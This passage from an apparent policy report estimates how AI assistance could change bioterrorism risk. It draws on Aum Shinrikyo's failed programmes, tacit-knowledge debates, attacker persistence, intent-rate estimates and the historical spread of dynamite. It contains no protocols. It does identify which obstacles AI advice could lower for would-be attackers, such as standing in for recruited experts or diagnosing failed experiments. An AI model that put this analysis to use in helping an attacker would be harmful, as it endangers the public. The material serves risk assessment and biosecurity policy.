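Ricin, a plant toxin, shows how large the gap could be. About eight ricin incidents in the United States have become public this century, but some experts believe there are more than ten attempts a year. If they are right, there have been over 250 attempts in 25 years, and the public knows of about 3% of them. The experts' figure is not a count, and it depends on what they call an attempt, which might include acquiring a little ricin without ever trying to hurt anyone.

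The rule of three also applies to attempts. None of the eight public incidents caused mass deaths, so the chance per attempt could be as high as 31%. (This is the exact figure, because the shortcut is inaccurate for so few cases.) If there were really 250 attempts, the limit falls to 1.2%. But the limit on the yearly rate hardly changes, going from 10% (eight attempts in 25 years at 31% each) to 12% (ten attempts a year at 1.2% each).

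Undercounting therefore matters little for estimating the past rate of large attacks, but it matters a good deal for estimating the effect of AI, which depends on the number of willing attackers, as in the two hypothetical worlds described earlier. Ricin does not spread between people, so the figures cannot be applied directly to an engineered virus. They do suggest that public cases are a weak guide to how many people try.

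### Whether to use a number at all

Some analysts conclude that the data cannot support any usable probability. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, argued in *Rare Events* (2009) against trying to predict extreme terrorism on the scale of 11 September. The report's central claim, quoted in Aftergood's *JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events* (2009), is that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". A weather forecaster can check hundreds of forecasts of a 30% chance of rain against what happened, but nobody can do this for a forecast of a 1% yearly chance of an attack that has never occurred.

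Some people had proposed relaxing the normal standards of scientific testing because the threat was urgent. According to Inside Defense's *Known Unknowns*, JASON thought this was misguided. JASON compared the problem to curing cancer or predicting earthquakes, where progress comes in many small steps and the need will last for years.

JASON did allow that analysts might assume a link between rare events and more frequent ones that they can model reliably, as the power-law studies do. Its report even included such an estimate, a 23% chance that an attack as large as 11 September would occur between 1968 and 2006. Clauset and Woodard redid the calculation with corrected inputs and got 18%, or 32% when they used only attacks that killed ten or more.

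The assumption is more plausible for some events than for others. The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) distinguishes rare events among many similar ones from events that are possible but have never been seen. A bombing that kills 3,000 people is an extreme case of something common, but an epidemic started by a terrorist has no smaller versions in the record, so JASON's exception helps little with it.

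In 2008 a committee of the US National Academies raised a different criticism in its review of the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment. The department had assigned probabilities to a long series of steps in an attack, including the terrorists' choices. The committee objected that terrorists respond to defences, so the assessment should model their choices instead of giving them fixed probabilities. It advised against using the assessment until the department had corrected it. The same objection applies to Righetti's intent rates, which stay the same however well defended the target is. The committee still wanted the department to calculate the risk, but with a better method.

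The usual reply to the sceptics is that decisions rely on probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a safeguard costs an AI developer $100 million a year and would prevent an attack that kills a million people. At roughly the value of a life that Righetti uses, those deaths would cost about $8 trillion, so the safeguard is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of the attack by more than about 1 in 80,000. A developer who weighs costs this way and rejects the safeguard is acting as if the reduction were smaller than that. Refusing to state a probability does not remove this assumption and makes it harder for others to challenge.

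This reply shows that a number is unavoidable, but any particular number may still be unreliable. Stating one can also do harm, as the Lugar survey's 50% did. Righetti's review of earlier work describes a compromise that some risk analysts call "semi-quantitative". It combines simple models with a written account of the threat and a range of expert opinion, so that readers can see where the figures come from.

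Rough figures like these can be enough to decide whether to add a safeguard, as with Righetti's dollar range. In the example above, even if the yearly chance of an attack were only 0.1%, the safeguard would pay for itself if it prevented about one attack in 80.

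## Aum Shinrikyo and whether lack of skill stopped past attackers

No terrorist has killed large numbers of people with a biological weapon, and how much AI could change that depends on why. If past attackers failed for lack of skill, an AI system that supplies it could remove the main obstacle, but expert advice might change less if they failed because of poor organisation or bad luck. Much of the evidence comes from one group, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which ran the largest known biological weapons programme outside a state. *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) describes the cult as the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services and policy makers, so misreading its history could distort many threat assessments.

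### A rich cult and its weapons

Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, traces the cult to a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, an acupuncturist who later renamed himself Shoko Asahara, founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Righetti cites estimates that it was worth $500 million to $2 billion, adjusted for inflation, and spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Al-Qaeda spent about $900,000, also adjusted for inflation, on the attacks of 11 September 2001.

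Asahara at first predicted an apocalypse, then taught that only his followers would survive it, and finally decided that they should bring it about. The cult's violence escalated gradually. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and the leaders secretly burned his body. The next year they killed a friend of the drowned man who wanted to leave the cult, and later a lawyer who represented members' families, together with his wife and one-year-old son. Bleek thinks the cult turned to mass killing after Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, in which it spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

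About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. They made serious attempts with two agents, a toxin and a bacterium, and released material several times between 1990 and 1993. Bleek finds no sign that any of this harmed anyone, even the cult members who accidentally exposed themselves. Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

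The cult's chemical programme ran alongside the biological one and eventually replaced it. In June 1994, members released a nerve agent in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a land dispute involving the cult. Eight people died, one of them only in 2008, and several hundred fell ill. The police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. In March 1995, with a police raid approaching, the cult hurriedly carried out a second attack, on the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people died, by the usual count. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) puts the injured at more than 5,500, and a newspaper column quoted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) puts them at 6,252. Many of them had only mild symptoms.

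The two attacks killed 21 people. If the $60 million estimate is about right, the cult spent nearly $3 million per death, while al-Qaeda spent about $300 per death in 2001. (The comparison is a little unfair to Aum's weapon makers, because the $60 million also covers the projects that killed nobody.)

Most of what outsiders know about the biological programme comes from the people who ran it. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had caused the casualties. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), a study published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed former leaders, some of them on death row. They relied on memories of events up to twenty years old, and they accept that gaps remain. Japan executed Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018, so researchers can no longer question them.

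### Skill, management or luck

The first argument that lack of skill was the barrier concerns the training of the people involved. Endo had studied viruses, but the cult worked with bacteria and a bacterial toxin, and Bleek says Endo lacked the practical knowledge for that work. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig said at the launch of the study that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas appropriately trained chemists can follow a recipe.

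The chemical programme is the best evidence for this reading. It had the same leader, money and need for secrecy as the biological programme, but it produced a weapon that killed people, so bad management alone can't explain why the biological programme failed. Bad management could still be a cause, because it may do more damage in biology. Living organisms behave unpredictably, so the people working with them have to share results and admit mistakes, which is hard in a secretive group with an absolute leader.

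There is plenty of evidence that Aum managed its weapons programmes badly. According to the findings that Wittes reprints, the leaders did most of the key work themselves, which kept it secret but cut them off from other people's skills. The hierarchy also gave power and resources to members with poor judgement about the programmes. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because it feared the police could trace its purchases. After police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land deal in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, although the police did not know about the weapons. It resumed biological work in 1992, apparently on a whim of Asahara's.

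Haste also undermined the cult's efforts. The cult began producing in bulk without any evidence that it had a dangerous agent, and it released the material even though its own tests of the toxin had shown no effect. Expert advice would have been of little use to leaders who ignored those results.

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) generalises this reading. Drawing on a study of the American and Soviet weapons programmes, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that success depends on how a programme organises and manages its people, as well as on its information and expertise. She finds the same constraints in South Africa's programme and in Aum. Secrecy makes them worse, because people who must hide their work from colleagues learn less from them.

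On the third reading, Aum was unlucky, and a similar group might succeed. Bleek partly supports this, attributing the failure as much to the cult's "bungling approach" as to the difficulty of the task. Danzig's team warns that a group's failures may be less a reason for comfort than a sign that it will succeed if it persists, as Aum eventually did with chemicals. The team also found that the chemical programme was more capable than the Tokyo attack suggested. The death toll there was probably low partly because the attack was rushed.

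One failure is also weak evidence that a task is hard. Suppose a group with Aum's resources had a 50% chance of success if biological weapons were fairly easy, and a 5% chance if they were very hard. The group would then have a 50% chance of failing in the first case and a 95% chance in the second, so a failure favours "very hard" by less than two to one. Aum's repeated releases add little evidence, because the most likely explanation for all of the failures is that the cult never had a dangerous agent.

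Luck is still the weakest of the three explanations for the biological failure, because the cult did not come close to succeeding. Bleek calls the failure "over determined", meaning that the cult would have failed for several separate reasons. If it had obtained a dangerous agent, it would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had managed to grow the agent, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves, and few outsiders would have fallen ill.

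AI advice would have helped with some of these problems more than others.

| Problem in the biological programme | Would AI advice have helped? |
|---|---|
| Endo had trained on viruses but worked with bacteria | Probably, by explaining what was going wrong |
| The leaders kept the work to themselves | Partly, by standing in for specialists they dared not recruit |
| People with poor judgement had authority | Only if they took the advice |
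| The cult went ahead after its own tests had failed | Hardly, because it already had the answer |
| Fear of the police interrupted the work | Only indirectly, if the work took less time |

The second row matters most for choosing between the readings. Secrecy was one reason the cult lacked skill, so "skill" and "management" are partly the same explanation. A group normally has to choose between recruiting experts, any of whom might talk, and doing without them. An AI system would ease this trade-off between expertise and secrecy. Someone who agrees with Ouagrham-Gormley about why covert programmes fail could therefore still expect AI to help such programmes.

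A group as inept as Aum would gain more from advice that helped moderately with every obstacle than from advice that removed one. Suppose a group faces four obstacles and has a one in four chance of overcoming each, so its overall chance is one in 256. Removing one obstacle would raise that to one in 64, and the group would still almost certainly fail. Raising its chance at every obstacle to one in two would make the overall chance one in 16.

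### Can AI teach what experts cannot write down?

Whether AI could give that kind of help depends partly on what skill consists of. Ouagrham-Gormley expanded her article into a 2014 book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*. *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (2016), a review of the book, credits it with dispelling the popular belief that governments and terrorist groups can easily develop biological weapons. She argues that the main obstacle is specialised knowledge, much of it tacit, meaning it is hard to put into words.

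Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes largely from interviews with former weapons scientists. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet laboratory, founded in the 1970s, whose staff included leading virologists. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with teachers from an established weapons facility. American scientists told her they had needed about two decades. She also says that expertise with one organism does not carry over to another, so a group that fails with one and switches to the next, as Aum did, has to start again. When she asked former weapons scientists whether terrorists could do the work, they tended to say it was easy, then changed their minds as they went through the stages.

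One of her examples comes from physics. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported quality measurements for sapphire crystals that were so high that Western scientists suspected them of inventing the results. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and demonstrated the method. He hung the crystal from a thread greased with oil from his own skin, while the British used animal grease. Even after watching him, the British team took about a year to match his results.

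The sapphire story helps in thinking about AI because it involves two obstacles. Nobody in the West knew about the skin oil, though one sentence would have been enough to explain it. Learning the technique then took a year of practice, which no explanation could replace. A language model can pass on the first kind of knowledge if somebody has written it down, and it may even guess it. It can shorten the practice only by diagnosing mistakes, and the learner still has to practice.

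Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, complain that people on all sides of this debate understand tacit knowledge poorly and often ignore it. But they also argue that information and communications technology has already eroded parts of the barrier that tacit knowledge poses.

Others go further and argue that the history is out of date, and Righetti collected their arguments from interviews and reading. Many claims about tacit knowledge rest on cases from the 1980s and 1990s. Since then, procedures have become simpler, manufacturers sell kits for steps that used to take skill, and researchers have put video demonstrations online. AI systems also answer questions that virologists wrote to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience, which suggests that some supposedly tacit knowledge was only hard to find. GPT-6 Astra's score on OpenAI's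 virology questions, more than double the virologists' average, also suggests this.

According to a summary by her employer, George Mason University (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley responds that new tools bring new problems that take new expertise to solve. Similarly, according to the book, machines seldom automate a whole task, and their users still have to recognise and correct errors. Righetti's interviewees also disagreed about this. Some said that new students need months to carry out such procedures even with supervision, while others said that talent varies so much that a few beginners might learn fast.

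The state programmes are an imperfect guide to what a terrorist would need. The Soviet Union spent about $35 billion and the United States $700 million, according to the book's estimates, which Righetti cites. Those governments wanted weapons that military commanders could store, aim and rely on, so their decades of work probably overstate what a less demanding attacker would need. But the five years that the Soviet virologists spent are hard to dismiss, because they had advantages that a lone attacker lacks, including an expert teacher in the building.

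On balance, the history is good evidence that written information alone was not enough in the past. It is weaker evidence about a tool that answers questions, looks at photographs of a failed experiment and suggests what to try next. Such a tool does part of a supervisor's job, and only laboratory trials with novices can measure how much. The history suggests that those trials should test whether people can carry on when a procedure that worked for someone else fails for them.

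### How long attackers keep trying

Skill takes time to acquire, and most people who start on an attack don't persist. Righetti estimates that half of attackers drop out each time the effort required doubles. On that estimate, about 1/*t* of the people who put in at least a month are still trying after *t* months, so only about 4% last two years.

Cutting the time a task takes therefore raises the number of people who persist long enough to finish it by the same factor. If a year's work took three months, four times as many people would finish it.

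The table below combines this curve with the median chances of success that experts and superforecasters gave for science graduates. Each person gets the chance for the shortest time their row covers, and anyone who lasts less than the shortest period in the survey gets zero.

| How long a person keeps trying | Share of attackers | Chance of success now | Chance if AI halves the work |
|---|---|---|---|
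| 1 to 1.5 months | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 to 3 months | 33% | 0 | 0.8% |
| 3 to 6 months | 17% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 7% |
| A year or more | 8% | 7% | at least 7% |
| All | 100% | 1% | at least 2% |

Halving the work doubles the overall success rate, from about 1% to about 2%. Nearly all of the gain comes from people who would have given up within a year. AI would have to do much more than halve the work to reach the 11% in Righetti's AI scenario. Even if it compressed a year's work into a month, graduates' success rate would be certain to reach only about 7%, unless the work also became easier.

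The curve is uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the share of attackers who last a year is 2% to 30%. In the past plots he examined, between 46% and 58% of attackers lasted three months and between 5% and 45% lasted a year, depending on how one reads the cases, so cutting a year's work to three months could leave the number who finish almost unchanged or raise it nearly twelvefold. The people he surveyed expected biological attackers to give up faster than his curve implies, with about 35% lasting three months and 5% a year. By their estimates, the same cut would raise the number who finish sevenfold.

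Advice can also speed up only part of the work. Suppose half of a year-long project is waiting for deliveries or for experiments to run. Advice that halved the rest would cut the project to nine months, and only a third more people would finish.

AI might also affect persistence directly, which the curve leaves out. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks scientists keep trying after repeated failures when they have seen somebody else succeed, because they know the result is possible. A chatbot that explains why an experiment failed might give a discouraged person a similar reason to go on, or it might correctly tell them that they are far from succeeding.

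On this curve, only about one attacker in 36 would persist as long as Aum, which kept returning to biological weapons over about three years, with a long break. Faster progress would have given the cult more attempts, but a lack of attempts was not why it failed. A lone attacker who gives up after two months is limited by the number of attempts, so Aum's history is weak evidence of what faster progress would let that person do.

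Aum Shinrikyo eventually gave up on biological weapons and turned to chemical ones. Some of the plotters in Binder's data also changed weapons. So the number of people who persist with a biological weapon depends partly on how easy the alternatives look. An AI system that sped up biological work could lead some people to persist who would otherwise have switched to bombs or guns, but one that made every kind of attack easier might not change their choice of weapon much.

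## How many people want mass casualties

Unlike most terrorists, Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a vast scale. That difference matters for AI because better tools do no harm in the hands of people who would never use them. *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) compares two imaginary worlds. In one, nearly everybody can get many weapons that could destroy the planet. In the other, a quarter of the population has access to a single such weapon. The second world is safer judged by technology alone, but it would be more dangerous if a few of its people wanted to use the weapon and everyone in the first world was peaceful.

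Nobody has a good count of the people who would use a mass-casualty weapon. Righetti says his intervals are wide mainly because the intent rate among biology PhDs and the size of the worst epidemics are unknown.

### Why most terrorists hold back

Attackers who want attention or disruption can often get it without killing many people. The Oregon cult only wanted to keep voters at home. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the most skilled biological attacker on record was not seeking a high death toll either. Righetti says Bruce Ivins wanted political support for his own vaccine research, and the first letters told recipients to take penicillin. Yet thirteen years later the US biodefence budget was nearly 11 times its size at the time of the attack, according to *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (2023).

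Most groups also depend on a wider population for recruits, money and shelter, and a contagious disease could kill those people too. *Going Viral*, a 2022 article in CTC Sentinel, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, gives this as the main reason groups with limited goals would avoid contagious biological weapons. Covid-19 caused major outbreaks in virtually every country. Even with a disease that spread less easily, an attacker could not predict which communities it would reach.

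Guns and bombs are also familiar, and terrorists are often wary of untried methods. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan to use several aircraft on 11 September 2001 because of its "scale and complexity". They went ahead anyway, so a lack of precedent doesn't always deter terrorists. Righetti also mentions the opposing argument that a novel weapon might attract an attacker because it would shock people and fill the news.

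### What al-Qaeda and Islamic State chose

Al-Qaeda wanted to kill thousands of people. Harmouch (2026) reports in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that American forces searched the group's Afghan compounds after the 2001 attacks and found written plans for chemical weapons, laboratories for chemical and biological work, and videotapes of experiments, and that the group had ties to Pakistani nuclear scientists. According to War on the Rocks, biological weapons seem to have been a priority for al-Qaeda in the 1990s, and Islamic State also tried to buy, steal or develop them.

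Neither group is known to have put serious work into a disease that spreads between people. Righetti reports that both directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax instead of a contagious disease like Ebola.

Public statements from jihadists are consistent with wanting weapons of limited reach. In November 2001 Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent", according to another article from the Combating Terrorism Center. Investigators have never found evidence of a nuclear weapon, so this was probably a bluff. In 2003 a militant Saudi cleric gave religious approval for using weapons of mass destruction on large numbers of American civilians, but an epidemic would have spread to other people too.

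A capable AI system might change these groups' choices if they avoided contagious agents because the work was too hard, but not if they did so to protect their own side. Righetti's sources support both explanations, and many of them give difficulty as the reason no terrorist has succeeded with an infectious agent. Both motives could also apply, since a group has little reason to argue about the morality of a weapon it can't build. So what jihadist groups did in the past is weaker evidence of what they would do with better tools than it first appears.

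### Who the exceptions are

Some people's goals require mass death. *Going Viral* puts apocalyptic cults, some extreme environmentalists and parts of the far right in this group, and says that cults like Aum probably have the strongest interest in sophisticated biological weapons. RISE, a small group in 1970s Chicago, wanted to kill most of humanity and repopulate the planet with enlightened environmentalists. Police arrested its two leaders before they had harmed anyone. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), they then jumped bail, hijacked a plane and reached Cuba.

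In two 2018 papers, the philosopher Emile Torres tried to catalogue the people who want mass casualties. *Who shapes global risk* counts these papers among the major early works on who might destroy the world, on purpose or by accident. Torres's groups include religious believers who think the world must end before it can be saved, people who hate humanity or think that ending life would end suffering, and radical environmentalists, some of whom have written that they would welcome a new virus that killed people. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023), Torres suggested combining this approach with an account of who would bear most responsibility for a catastrophe, since people can cause one without wanting to. An estimate of how many people want mass casualties would not count those people.

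One of the 2018 papers describes 15 people with motives of this kind, but Righetti thinks only about three are close to the attacker he has in mind. They are Seiichi Endo of Aum, the Unabomber Ted Kaczynski and Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine shooters. Only Endo worked on biological weapons, so counting the other two means guessing that they would have wanted a virus if they could have made one.

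Lone attackers have no followers to protect, which removes one of the strongest reasons for restraint. Many also aren't acting for a cause. *Going Viral* finds personal grudges, delusions and other idiosyncratic motives in about 17% of recorded bioterrorism incidents and among 23% of the perpetrators in a related database. But a grudge usually has a particular target. In a study of chemical and biological attackers, those with idiosyncratic motives mostly went after individuals, typically by contaminating food or products (27 of 51 cases). So having no followers to protect doesn't by itself make a lone attacker likely to kill indiscriminately.

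### Four estimates of the intent rate

Righetti expresses the intent rate per million person-years, where a person-year is one person observed for one year. His four methods gave very different estimates.

| Method | Attempts per million people-years | How Righetti treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Past CBRN cases | about 0.01 (science graduates) | Rough central value |
| Plots against US presidents | about 0.1 | Rough central value |
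| Surveys of extreme beliefs | 0.00002–0.01 | Lower bound |
| Forecasters' answers | 1–100 (biology PhDs), 0.01–100 (graduates) | Upper bound |

He starts with 48 past cases since 1993 of individuals seeking biological agents, 13 of which involved something other than a toxin. About half of the people whose education he could establish had a degree. Six or seven graduates in 30 years, out of roughly 21 million, is one in 100 million a year, or 0.01 per million. This count includes many people who would not have wanted an epidemic and misses many similar people who never became publicly known. He assumes that these two errors roughly cancel.

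Rose Hadshar went through groups that had sought CBRN weapons and judged which would have pursued a pandemic agent if the biology had been feasible. She found one strong case, Aum, and six possible ones, including RISE, al-Qaeda and Islamic State. She expected about 2.5 of these to be true cases since 1970, or about 0.002 per million. Her estimate depends on why the jihadist groups chose the weapons they did, which is unresolved.

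The comparison with presidents uses 32 known plots since the Second World War. Righetti assumes that people worldwide attempt epidemic terrorism about as often, per person, as Americans plot against presidents. In his main table, he divides the 32 plots by 400 million people-years, which gives about 0.1 per million. This looks like a mistake, because his appendix starts from an average of 175 million American adults, which over nearly 80 years makes about 14 billion people-years. That gives one plot per 400 million people-years, or a little over 0.002 per million, about 40 times lower than the figure in the table.

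The corrected figure almost matches Hadshar's, but the match offers limited reassurance because choosing presidential plots as the comparison was a judgement. Righetti also considered more common kinds of violence, such as mass shootings in the United States (about 0.08 per million person-years) and airline pilots who deliberately crash (about 0.3), and thought epidemic terrorism was at least ten times rarer than either.

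Forecasters gave much higher numbers. In a survey that Righetti helped run, 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters estimated what share of biology experts, and of other people, would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon. His appendix summarises the answers as about one in 100,000 for biology experts and one in 10 million for others. The world has 150,000 biology PhDs, so the first figure implies one or two of them a year. Two respondents' answers implied one in 1,000, or 150 PhDs a year. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question. People also struggle to tell very small probabilities apart, such as one in a million and one in a billion.

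Righetti's final value for graduates, which his headline results depend on, is 0.03 per million. His appendix averages the methods to about 0.001 per million, with a range of 0.0002 to 0.02, so the final value is about 30 times the appendix's best guess and above the top of its range. He may have meant to allow for attempts that never became public. If he didn't, and all his intent rates should be divided by 30, the baseline risk of an epidemic would fall from 0.16% a year to about 0.005%, or about one epidemic every 19,000 years.

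The final values also seem high compared with the historical record. They imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, or nearly 80 in three decades. The public record for that period contains the 13 people already mentioned, only some of whom wanted an epidemic. Several of the experts Righetti interviewed described such attempts as plausible "once-in-a-generation" events. His rates could still be right if most attempts leave no trace, as may be true of attempts with ricin.

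### People who say it and people who act

Estimating intent from beliefs gives the lowest numbers, because very few people who endorse mass death act on that belief. Righetti distinguishes between people who tell a pollster that a pandemic would be good for the planet, people who would press a button to start one, and people who would try to build a virus. The intent rate should include only the last group.

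He began by comparing the size of online forums for misanthropes, deep ecologists and believers in an apocalypse with the size of forums for mainstream movements that pollsters have measured. The comparison suggested that roughly 0.2% of American adults hold beliefs whose extreme version could justify causing an epidemic. Many people on online forums are joking or provoking others, so the real share may be much smaller.

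To estimate how many would act, he used data on better-documented causes. By his estimate, about 185,000 Americans think that suicide bombing in defence of Islam can be justified, and about 29 a year joined jihadist groups abroad, or one in 6,300 each year. Of some 450,000 people on the American far right who think political murder can be justified, fewer than one a year committed an extremist killing, or about one in 650,000 each year. The share who act therefore varies about a hundredfold, depending on the cause and on whether "acting" means joining a group or killing somebody. He also guessed that 10% to 50% of those who did act would choose an epidemic weapon.

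| Americans of working age | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Total | 210 million |
| Hold a belief that could justify an epidemic | 330,000 |
| Support violence in its name | 27,000 |
| Try to cause an epidemic in a given year | 0.1 |

These figures imply 270,000 supporters of violence, and more than three million people with the underlying belief, for each attempt in a given year. Counting online posts by people who wish for human extinction would therefore be almost useless for estimating the rate of attacks without data on how often such people act. The method also leaves out attackers with no ideology, so Righetti treats its result as a lower bound. He gives the example of the man who shot at Donald Trump in 2024, who had no clear political motive.

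### What the spread does to an estimate

These rates range from 0.00002 to 100 per million. Because the model multiplies its factors, its estimate also varies five-million-fold across that range. The table below applies some of the rates to graduates only, using Righetti's baseline of 100,000 who are able to carry out an attack and a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic.

| Intent rate per million | Basis | Graduates who try | Epidemics they cause |
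|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | Beliefs, low end | One every 2,500 years | One every 2.5 million years |
| 0.002 | Presidential plots, corrected | One every 25 years | One every 25,000 years |
| 0.01 | Past CBRN cases | One every 5 years | One every 5,000 years |
| 0.1 | Presidential plots, as published | 2 a year | One every 500 years |
| 100 | Forecasters, high end | 2,000 a year | 2 a year |

The historical record can rule out the last row. If more than about 3 per million graduates had the intent, they alone would push the yearly risk above the 6% limit implied by fifty quiet years. (The true limit is somewhat looser, because fewer people had the skills in earlier decades.) The record hardly constrains intent rates below 3 per million.

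The average also depends heavily on the top of the range. If an estimator finds 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per million equally plausible, the middle of that range is about 0.03, but the average is 0.28, and 90% of it comes from the highest value. Similarly, the median in Righetti's belief estimate is 0.1 attempts a year and the mean is 0.46. An estimate of expected deaths therefore depends largely on how much weight the estimator gives the highest rates, for which the evidence is weakest. Righetti expects further research to narrow this range less than the ranges for his other factors.

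### Does capability create intent?

Righetti has good reason to raise the intent rate in his AI scenario, because making a weapon much easier to build would very likely change some people's plans. If a weapon took a year of work and had a 1% chance of success, an attacker would need an average of 100 years of work per success. If it took three months and had a 20% chance, the average would be 15 months.

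In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) similarly judge that AI help with planning will probably raise the rate of attempted attacks, because it lets more people plan one on their own. They think skills brought home from war zones are unlikely to raise the rate of attempts but would make attempts more likely to succeed. They stress that they are judging only the direction of each change, not its size.

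Greater capability may sometimes only reveal an intent that was already there. Righetti cites Kaczynski and Aum as attackers who might have turned to viruses if modern biology had been within their reach. For the estimate, it makes little difference whether AI gives someone the wish to kill or removes what kept them from acting on it, because either way there is one more attempt.

Forecasters seem to think biology experts are more likely than other people to want mass casualties. They put the rate about 100 times higher for experts, compared with 10 times in Righetti's estimate. There is little evidence from actual attackers, and Ivins is the usual example. The number of biologists has also grown without more attacks, which counts against a strong effect.

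Intent also changes for reasons that have little to do with technology. Some studies suggest that news coverage of suicides and public shootings prompts imitation. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and about half came from people inspired by a group but not connected to it. In the data Righetti uses, serial killing in the United States fell more than sixfold between its peak in the 1980s and the early 2010s. Both changes are larger than the doubling Righetti attributes to AI, so even a real effect of AI on intent could be hard to distinguish from a change with other causes.

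Covid-19 tested whether publicity alone is enough to draw terrorists to biological weapons. In May 2020, CIR Magazine's *COVID-19 may reignite interest in biological weapons, terrorism risk experts warn* reported on a study by Andrew Silke, a terrorism researcher at Cranfield University. Islamic State and some right-wing extremists did talk about exploiting the virus. But RAND's *Implications of the Pandemic for Terrorist Interest in Biological Weapons*, which examined al-Qaeda and Islamic State, concluded that both groups were unlikely to pursue biological weapons because doing so is difficult and easier alternatives exist. *Going Viral* reached a similar conclusion about terrorists in general, predicting that the pandemic would encourage the few groups that want global destruction and discourage most others, with little net effect. Binder's database, which also covers individuals, shows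 no surge in CBRN events in the years that followed.

This is the best evidence that intent does not simply follow news coverage. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the pandemic showed everyone what a virus could do but did not make one easier to build. The groups RAND studied also had the most to lose from an uncontrolled disease. Nobody has comparable evidence on lone attackers. *Going Viral* acknowledges that some apocalyptic group may draw its own lesson from the pandemic decades from now.

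In Righetti's AI scenario, doubling the intent rate for people without PhDs gives a 1.1% yearly chance of an epidemic, and raising it tenfold gives 4.7%. A tenfold rise is not absurd if AI reduces the effort enough. Righetti's rates describe people who would work for a month or more. The easier an attack becomes, the closer the relevant group comes to everyone who would press a button to carry one out, and nobody knows how many such people there are.

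## What earlier technologies did to terrorism

Righetti had to guess how many more people would attempt an attack if AI made one easier. Earlier inventions also made some kinds of attack easier, so they offer a second reference class. For each invention, an estimator can look at which terrorists adopted it, how long they took, and whether they then carried out more attacks or killed more people per attack.

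*Power to the People* (2019), by the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, traces how dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle spread from their inventors to violent groups. *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021) describes her theory that such groups adopt weapons that are cheap, simple and easy to carry. These usually come from "open" revolutions, in which anyone can buy an invention and find new uses for it. In "closed" revolutions, such as nuclear weapons, governments or scientists control access. *Four Waves of Modern Terrorism* (2006), by the political scientist David Rapoport, divides terrorism since 1879 into anarchist, anti-colonial, New Left and religious waves. Each completed wave lasted about a generation and had its own tactics.

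### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for use in mining and construction. Nitroglycerin was already as powerful, but it was so unstable that it often killed the people handling it, and dynamite removed much of that danger. Rivals soon sold as many as 125 varieties, and governments were reluctant to restrict a product that railways and mines relied on. Armies found dynamite too unstable for artillery, so terrorists used it more than soldiers did.

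Terrorist bombings with dynamite began about 13 years after it was patented in 1867. In 1880 the Russian group Narodnaya Volya set off dynamite in the Winter Palace in St Petersburg, killing 11 soldiers, and the next year the group killed the Tsar with hand-thrown bombs. Irish-American groups bombed British cities from 1881 to 1885, and anarchists in France, Spain and the United States followed. Rapoport, in *Waves of Global Terrorism*, credits dynamite with letting individuals and small groups carry out bombings.

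Bombings certainly became more common, although nobody kept a count like START's. Few of them killed many people. The Irish-American campaign killed only a handful, including some of the bombers. Historians put the number of people killed by anarchists outside Russia between 1880 and 1914 in the low hundreds, fewer than some single truck bombs have killed since. Anarchists killed their most famous victims with older weapons, stabbing the French president in 1894 and shooting the king of Italy in 1900 and the American president William McKinley in 1901. Terrorists killed far more people in Russia, especially from 1905 to 1907, but many of them used revolvers.

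Anarchist terrorism then faded, although dynamite was as easy to buy as ever. Rapoport says this happened because the movement had failed, many anarchists had turned to trade unions, and the police had changed their methods. A review in Lawfare calls this one of the weakest passages in his book. The historian Randall Law also complains that Rapoport's scheme leaves out the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century, the violence of the Ku Klux Klan and other white supremacists after the American Civil War. That campaign did not depend on any new weapon.

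### Vehicle bombs

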